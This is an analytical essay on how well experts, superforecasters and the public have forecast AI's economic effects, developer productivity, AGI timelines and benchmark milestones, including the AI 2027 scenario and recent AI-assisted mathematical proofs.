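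| Median forecast of annual US growth | Overall, 2025–2029 | If AI progress is rapid, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | If AI progress is rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, so the overall forecasts for this decade imply almost no change. Forecasts for moderate progress fell between the overall forecasts and those for rapid progress. If the three scenarios average out to the overall forecasts, the forecasts for slow progress must be below them.

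The economists seem to have considered more than AI. To explain their forecasts, they cited slow adoption, an ageing population, government responses and shortages of infrastructure. Experts also expected that if AI progressed rapidly, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, but they attributed only about half of that fall to AI.

Other results are consistent with focalism. The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% is higher than the typical government and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Eight hours of questions about AI might raise anyone's estimate of its importance. But the official forecasters may have thought too little about AI, and the survey may have corrected that error. AI experts also expected more growth than economists did from the same rapid progress, and the gap widened from 0.4 percentage points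 this decade to 1.8 points in the late 2040s. Focalism may be worse for distant events, which would explain the widening, but so would a reasonable belief that AI's effects will build on one another.

Karger and colleagues nearly ran the experiment that could separate these explanations. They told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it, and asked them to consider that regulation, social norms and integration problems could delay its use. This reminder resembles the football fans' diary, but all the participants received it, so nobody can tell how much it changed their answers. If a future survey gave the reminder to a random half of participants, and that half expected smaller effects from the same capabilities, this would be direct evidence of focalism about AI.

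### What the experts disagree about

The design did allow Karger and colleagues to separate disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is from disagreement about how it would affect growth. Two economists might both expect growth of 6% if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, but disagree about the chance of rapid progress. If one puts it at 50% and the other at 10%, their overall forecasts are 4.0% and 2.4%. Another two might both give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but disagree about its effect. If one thinks it would bring 8% growth and the other 3%, their overall forecasts are 3.8% and 2.3%, almost as far apart as the first pair's.

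Karger and colleagues found that differing beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy accounted for more of the experts' long-run disagreement than differing beliefs about how fast AI would progress. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. Differences between the groups were also small compared with those within each group. Even if everyone agreed on when AI would reach a given level, most of the disagreement about growth would remain. The experts are divided over how the rest of the economy would respond, which is what focalism would lead people to neglect.

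It is too early to tell which of them is right. The near-term question covers average growth over five years, so one strong year is weak evidence. If growth were 4% in one year and 2.4% in the other four, the average would be 2.7%. Even an average of 3.3%, which the economists expected under rapid AI progress, would be well within the range they thought plausible overall, and could have a cause other than AI.

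### Forecasts of time saved by software developers

In software development, researchers have compared forecasts of AI's effect with a measurement. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran with 16 experienced developers. The developers chose 246 real tasks from large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they used AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues also asked experts in economics and machine learning to forecast the result.

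| Time with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' own estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

Everyone expected AI to save time, but the work took longer with it. The estimate is 119 minutes, with a 95% interval of 102 to 139, and even the low end is far above all the forecasts.

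Focalism could explain this if the forecasters pictured the AI writing code and forgot the time people would spend instructing it, waiting for it and correcting its work. But the developers knew their projects well, and the experts had detailed descriptions of the projects and the study. A bigger problem for this explanation is that the developers still thought they had saved 20% after doing the work, when they no longer had to imagine how they would spend the time. Wilson and colleagues report that people also overestimate how much a past event affected their happiness, though by less than for future events, and the small drop from 24% to 20% fits that pattern. It is just as possible that work feels faster with AI even when it isn't.

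The slowdown finding is also out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second METR experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. AI cut the time per task by 18% among the ten developers who had taken part in the first study (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% among the 47 new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

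Both intervals include zero, but the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take them twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR concluded that the experiment gave an unreliable signal and that developers were likely getting more help from AI than in early 2025.

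The 18% saving among returning developers is close to the 24% the original group had forecast for the older tools. Given the wide interval, this could be luck, but a forecast that was badly wrong in spring 2025 may have been roughly right within a year. The developers may also have had some idea which tasks AI would help with. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the second experiment and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks.

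Newer models have shifted the results further. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two models, so it does not show how much time either saves over working without AI. The first trial remains good evidence that experts can misjudge AI's effect on real work, but it is not good evidence that AI slows developers down today.

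### Slow adoption and the reply to it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor centred their argument on the omitted steps in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually, and argued that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the view for a time of much stronger AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in AI itself will.

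Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases rapidly. Others answer that AI may speed up drug discovery, but that clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck. They criticise the first group for overlooking it and the second for assuming it is permanent. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing, and whether regulators could work differently.

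The usual reply is that sufficiently capable AI would remove many of the obstacles itself. A system that can do an accountant's job can probably also connect itself to a firm's records, rewrite its procedures, train its staff and draft its applications to the regulator. If so, a forecaster who pays little attention to adoption may not be making the football fans' mistake. Unlike the result of a game, which doesn't change next week's classes, AI could change how quickly everything around it adapts. Schkade and Kahneman's footnote also applies here, since AI might matter enough to deserve most of a forecaster's attention.

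Some evidence for the reply comes from METR's 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

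AI also spreads more easily in an AI company than almost anywhere else. Its staff build the tools they use, and they can test many of their ideas on a computer without waiting for patients or customers. A hospital has to deal with patients, regulators and insurers.

The formula for software applies to adoption too. Suppose a technology would normally take 20 years to spread through an industry. Twelve of those years are work that AI could do ten times faster, and the other eight are spent waiting for trial results, court rulings and votes. With AI's help, the total falls to 1.2 + 8, or 9.2 years. That is less than half the original delay, but 8 of those years are still waiting. Making the AI more capable would hardly help unless it also persuaded people to change the rules. For example, a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, unless regulators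 agree to accept a simulation or an earlier sign of success.

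## The case that forecasts put transformative AI too early

Forecasters who leave out years of waiting will give dates that are too early. For most of the field's history, people have accused AI researchers of predicting progress too early, and the forecasts of the field's founders provide plenty of evidence for this.

### Dates that came and went

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would convince 30% of its questioners that it was human after five minutes of conversation. In 1955 four scientists, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College, where they expected a small group to make "a significant advance" in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess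 champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". Two years later, Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation". A generation later, the field was emerging from an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapsed.

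Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in a talk that the Dartmouth group was basically predicting AGI, or something near it, after a few months' work. The group's proposal was more modest, but its prediction still failed. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the prediction "wildly inaccurate", but add that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate at the time. They think the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw the difficulties better, though he was an outsider whom AI researchers had less reason to trust. Dreyfus was not reliable either. In the same talk, Armstrong recalled that nine years after Dartmouth, Dreyfus was claiming that AI had nearly reached its limits.

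People remember these predictions partly because they failed so badly. Donald Michie's 1972 poll is less selective. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, which compiles early surveys, the answers were spread fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Many of Michie's respondents therefore did not forecast too early, even in the decade after Simon's and Minsky's predictions.

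### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a dataset instead of anecdotes. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if it gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year. A survey of several experts counted as one prediction, dated by its median respondent, so a poll like Michie's would count no more than one journalist's guess. If someone had only given a date for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged, since there were few such predictions and about as many were weaker as stronger. He also had to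 make judgment calls about phrases such as "during this century".

The resulting dates varied widely, and even experts' predictions were commonly fifty years apart. This disagreement is evidence of large errors, but not of a bias toward early or late dates. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular explanations for poor predictions.

The Maes-Garreau law, which *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly formulated in 2007, holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after, about 17% would have fallen there. The law therefore has very little support.

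The other saying is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far off for anyone to refute the prediction during the predictor's current career. Armstrong and Sotala did find a cluster here. Among people they labelled experts, 21 of 62 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 among those they labelled non-experts. They called the expert result weak evidence of a real preference for that range. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

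If people in every decade predict that transformative AI is twenty years away, most of them will be too early unless it arrives soon. But a forecaster can reasonably give that answer for a long time. Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI has a constant chance of about 3.4% of arriving each year. The median wait is then twenty years, and it stays twenty years until the AI arrives. The chance of sixty years passing without it is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so such a wait would count against the forecaster's estimate without refuting it.

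The failed predictions are also a biased sample. Until AI arrives, a predicted date can be proved wrong only by being too early. Someone who said in 1960 that AI would take 200 years could not have been proved wrong by 2012, even if they had greatly overestimated the wait. The 15 failures therefore show that some people predicted AI too early, but not that people generally did so.

### A misread column

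Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public dataset had a column for how each predictor had arrived at the date, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries, but no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts.

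The "expert" label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons for their dates and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. An expert who offered a model or an argument was therefore counted as a "non-expert". Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and two others appeared in both groups because they had made more than one prediction. Kaj Sotala confirmed the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). He attributed it to a misunderstanding between the co-authors about what the data meant, and pointed out that Grace could find it only because they had published the data.

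The cluster remains after the correction because it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. Across both groups, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong also reanalysed the data for Grace's post, using four groups that do reflect people's occupations.

| Predictor | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
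| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working specifically on AGI gave the earliest dates, much earlier than those from people outside the field, though Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". If the outsiders are right, the specialists' dates are decades too early.

### Why optimists make most of the predictions

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains how expert forecasts could be too early even if no expert reasons badly. A person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on unrelated things, such as their general optimism. Optimists are more likely to choose a career in AI, since few people want to work on something they expect to fail, and the most optimistic AI researchers are more likely to choose AGI. Experts would then give earlier dates than a random group of people who had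 learned the same facts.

A hypothetical example shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose that 10,000 students, if they all learned everything there is to know about AI, would split evenly between expecting transformative AI in 2045 and in 2075, for an average of 2060. If 6% of the optimists and 2% of the pessimists go into AI research, the field gains 300 optimists and 100 pessimists. Their average forecast is mid-2052, more than seven years earlier than the average for all the students, even though training has not changed anyone's mind.

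The selection biases forecasts mainly because researchers make far more predictions than other groups do for the size of their group. AI Impacts found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those at AGI researchers. Statements made since 2000 included 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. People who expect AI to take two centuries may also see little point in publishing a date.

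AI Impacts estimated the bias by comparing the groups' median predictions. AGI researchers predicted dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who predicted dates several decades earlier than outsiders. AI Impacts treats these gaps as an upper limit on the selection effect and concludes that published predictions probably lean early "by roughly decades". It also concedes that expertise could produce the same gaps, in which case AGI researchers' earlier dates may be more accurate.

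In 2021 Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, tried to correct for this bias. He assumed that people interested in AI lean towards early dates, and he put his median date for transformative AI at about 2060, which he now thinks was unreasonably late. A year later he moved it to 2050 because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and by the end of 2024 he had moved it to 2032. One case can't establish how large the bias is, but it shows the danger of correcting for a bias that nobody has measured.

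### Motives

AI Impacts also lists wishful thinking, self-serving bias and the planning fallacy as possible causes of early dates, but doesn't test any of them. The planning fallacy is people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take. Armstrong and Sotala cite research suggesting that project leaders estimate well when they aren't directly involved in the work. AI researchers are directly involved, so they could be expected to give early dates. But selection and expertise would also make their dates early, and the available predictions can't separate the three explanations.

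The Maes-Garreau law holds that people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive just within their own lifetimes. This would be a form of wishful thinking, but the law failed when tested against AI forecasts. Wishful thinking also poorly explains many of the current forecasts with the soonest dates, because the forecasters hope to be wrong. The AI 2027 team, for example, wants companies to pause.

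Company leaders have more obvious motives. An early date can help them raise money, recruit staff and persuade governments to take them seriously. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but asks for more precision and for intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. It calls the prediction unlikely to come true. If the prediction fails, that won't show whether Anthropic was exaggerating or honestly mistaken.

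A little evidence suggests that company forecasts are not pure salesmanship. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that some company researchers whom the team respects say in private, as well as in public, that AI will soon automate AI research, and salesmanship alone would not explain the private statements. Those researchers could still be fooling themselves, and many other researchers expect it to take longer. A company's motives are therefore a good reason to discount its date if nothing else supports it, but no study has measured how far such motives shift the dates.

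### AI 2027 as a test

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027. It describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. In the story, unreliable AI agents appear in mid-2025 and AI automates much of coding in early 2026. China then combines its AI projects into one national effort. During 2027, OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

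The AI 2027 scenario was never the team's median forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that specific stories are useful even though added detail makes them less likely to be true, and that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, that median had moved later, to 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Kokotajlo's mode, or single most likely year, was still 2027. A mode can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates.

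Several news articles missed this distinction when the team published new forecasts at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says they compared the old mode with a newer median or model output, which made the delay look larger than it was. It also gives both men's past medians for AGI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
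|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Between 2021 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later by roughly a year and a half in total. His forecasts do not fit the saying that AI is always twenty years away, because a date that stayed equally distant would have moved about one year later every year.

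In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in its AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, a year of the scenario would take about eighteen months. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the actual top score was 74.5%. AI was also speeding up research much less than predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

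The grade depends on some debatable choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged within categories before combining the categories. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%. On coding, the result depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. That length had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's model that reached superhuman coding in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

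A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, while the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what was predicted. This objection is serious because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but only indirect evidence that AI speeds up research.

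Other critics attacked the model behind the dates. The blogger titotal published a long critique, much of it aimed at the assumption that the length of tasks AI can do might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, task length becomes infinite after 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50 months. This holds whether AI starts with tasks of one minute or one day, so the assumption affects the date more than the current state of AI does. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, agrees that the assumption was unjustified. Its author had already set the probability of such growth to about zero when trying out the team's code.

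The team accepted some of the corrections. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of them and partly because METR had found that AI slowed experienced developers down, a finding that has since been superseded. A flawed model can still produce an accurate date, and in 2026 the evidence began to shift back towards the original forecast.

### How the charge looks in late 2026

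In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its median AGI forecasts about a year and a half earlier because AI had improved at coding faster than the team expected. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real-world progress was at 70% to 90% of the pace in the team's scenario. This estimate isn't fully comparable with the previous one because the team had dropped some expired predictions, including the incorrect ones about benchmark scores. The team counted its prediction of a Chinese national effort as a miss, and said its biggest error was its forecast of how much the public would care about AI.

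METR's November report on the acceleration at Anthropic brought the forecast dates forward again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from its figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

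Many people reached similar conclusions from the same report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She also notes that Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company wants to attract investors, but it could be sued for misleading them, so the statement deserves more weight than one made in an interview.

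*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people have moved their dates too far. METR's report is about automating AI research, so it gives no reason to change their mind to someone who expects AI to stall on skills that are hard to measure. Part of the acceleration at Anthropic may also come from giving researchers more computing power for experiments. Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, since they said in informal polls that it made them up to 12 times faster. OpenAI asked a more concrete question, and its median researcher would rather have given up 40% of the team's staff than go back from the newest models to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

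The two figures are closer than they look, because OpenAI's question compared new models with an older one, while Anthropic's compared AI with no AI. Tadepalli's strongest point is that automated research need not lead quickly to AI that can do everything else. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position in between in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. But he says that unless companies slow down, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

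Some older forecasts look less early than they once did. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of the years to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten later called a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight main predictions, three are on track, one is clearly wrong, and four are open or too early to judge. Kurzweil's claim that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 seems much less daring now than it did in 2012.

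People habitually forecast AI in "twenty years", but the accuracy of that forecast depends on when they make it. In 1965 it meant 1985, which was far too early, but in 2010 it meant 2030, which many well-informed people now consider realistic. Attendees of a 2009 conference on AGI gave a median of 2040 for human-level AI. Adding two decades to correct for the optimism of AGI researchers would have given 2060. The field's earlier optimism had evidently faded by 2006, when 82% of those polled at a meeting to mark fifty years since Dartmouth expected human-level AI to take more than another fifty years or never to arrive.

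Neither these later dates nor AI 2027's has been proven wrong yet, since AI has not transformed society and 2027 has not begun. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically possible. If companies or governments deliberately slow it down, 2027 could end without a superhuman AI researcher, and even then nobody would know whether the forecast had been too early.

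## The case that forecasts underestimate AI progress

No outcome can yet show whether forecasts of transformative AI are too early, but a fair number of predictions about nearer milestones, such as exam scores and mathematical proofs, have resolved. In most of the big misses about AI's technical abilities, AI reached the milestone sooner than forecasters expected, in some cases decades sooner.

### Four surprises in the XPT

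In the 2022 XPT, 169 subject experts and superforecasters were asked 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than participants expected on MATH (competition problems), the MMLU exam, and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

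| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

A single result like these would be weak evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress. Four are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how closely the outcomes are linked. Suppose each figure is the chance of progress at least that fast. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a chance of 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086, or about 0.2%, that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' would imply about 0.003%. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If nothing else mattered, the chance of all four could be as high as that of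 the least likely one, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The right figures are probably closer to these higher ones. The superforecasters therefore have good reason to think they underestimated AI progress, and the experts have a weaker reason.

Overall, superforecasters were about as accurate on the resolved questions as experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

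Individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But in AI, the best score on the MATH benchmark rose from about 7% when the tournament opened in June 2022 to almost 70% a year later. Expecting next year to look like this year works well on most subjects, and that habit may have made the superforecasters so cautious about AI.

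The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than their individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. Taking the median could not correct the AI forecasts because most participants erred in the same direction.

The Institute had also hoped to learn whose views about long-run risk deserve more trust. It found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. The accuracy scores are a crude test of judgment about AI because they also cover hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Still, the XPT's short-run results don't support either a high or a low estimate of the risk from AI.

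### Steinhardt's contest

XPT participants could have learned from an earlier contest. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created MATH, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. His *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

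| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. In 2021, the best system scored 6.9% on MATH, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected a score as high as 52% by 2025. AI came within two points of that score in 2022.

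The first MATH miss was so large partly because of timing. The 50.3% came from a language model called Minerva, whose developers published the score on the day the question resolved. The previous best was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier. The next year's result confirmed that the forecasters had underestimated progress. In 2021 they had expected 21% by June 2023, and the actual score was 69.6%.

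Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes averaged only about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide some forecasts could be. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, without that limit, from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score in 2026 would be higher than the one already reached in June 2022.

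Some forecasters then corrected the error. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's new forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile for MMLU, so neither was a surprise. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better, but Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. One participant in both contests suspected that Hypermind had anchored uninformed forecasters too low by displaying current scores.

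The XPT asked about 2024, so Steinhardt could judge its participants only against newer Metaculus forecasts. The AI experts looked better than the superforecasters by that measure. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the MATH benchmark in 2024 at 55%. They had not anticipated Minerva, but some experts may have heard about it in time.

Sarma and colleagues cite Steinhardt's contest as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. The first year's results support this better than the second year's. By 2023, people who followed AI closely and wrote down careful forecasts were roughly right. Steinhardt had expected experts to do worse than professional forecasters, but based this on hallway conversations.

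### Theorems expected in 2045 and 2050

The widest gaps between forecast and outcome are in mathematics. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues asked ESPAI respondents when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could get AI to do them within a year if it chose to. Each task drew about 250 answers. Respondents placed two mathematical tasks furthest in the future. They gave even odds that AI could prove theorems publishable in top journals by 2045, and even odds that it could solve long-standing problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, of which mathematicians had solved only one.

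According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by mid-August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions within a couple of months, and proof-checking software had verified the results. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day.

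MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search for the proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is unreadable in practice. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. A survey respondent who meant a readable proof found without human help could say that this one does not count. But after this year's results, few people would expect to wait until 2050 for a proof that meets both conditions.

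The early arrival does not by itself show that the respondents reasoned badly, because 27 years was only their median. If they expected the same chance of success each year until it happened, which is a simplification, a 50% chance within 27 years implies about a 7% chance within the first three. The equivalent figure for the publishable theorems is 9%. Both outcomes were unlikely under this assumption, but together they are hardly stronger evidence than one, because an AI that can help settle the Riemann hypothesis should also be able to prove lesser theorems.

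By 2025, forecasters had more evidence. Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's panellists that year for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem. The median expert said 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers. Experts disagreed widely with one another. For 2030, a quarter said at least 50% and another quarter said 10% or less.

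Part of that caution came from the question's resolution rules. The question resolves as "Yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution. If people found the solution with AI's help, a majority of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. Many of the doubters noted that the Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. Someone who saw a 30% chance of a proof by 2027, and a one-in-three chance that such a proof would be officially recognized by then, would have answered 10%. The 2027 question could still resolve as "No", even though AI has already done the mathematics.

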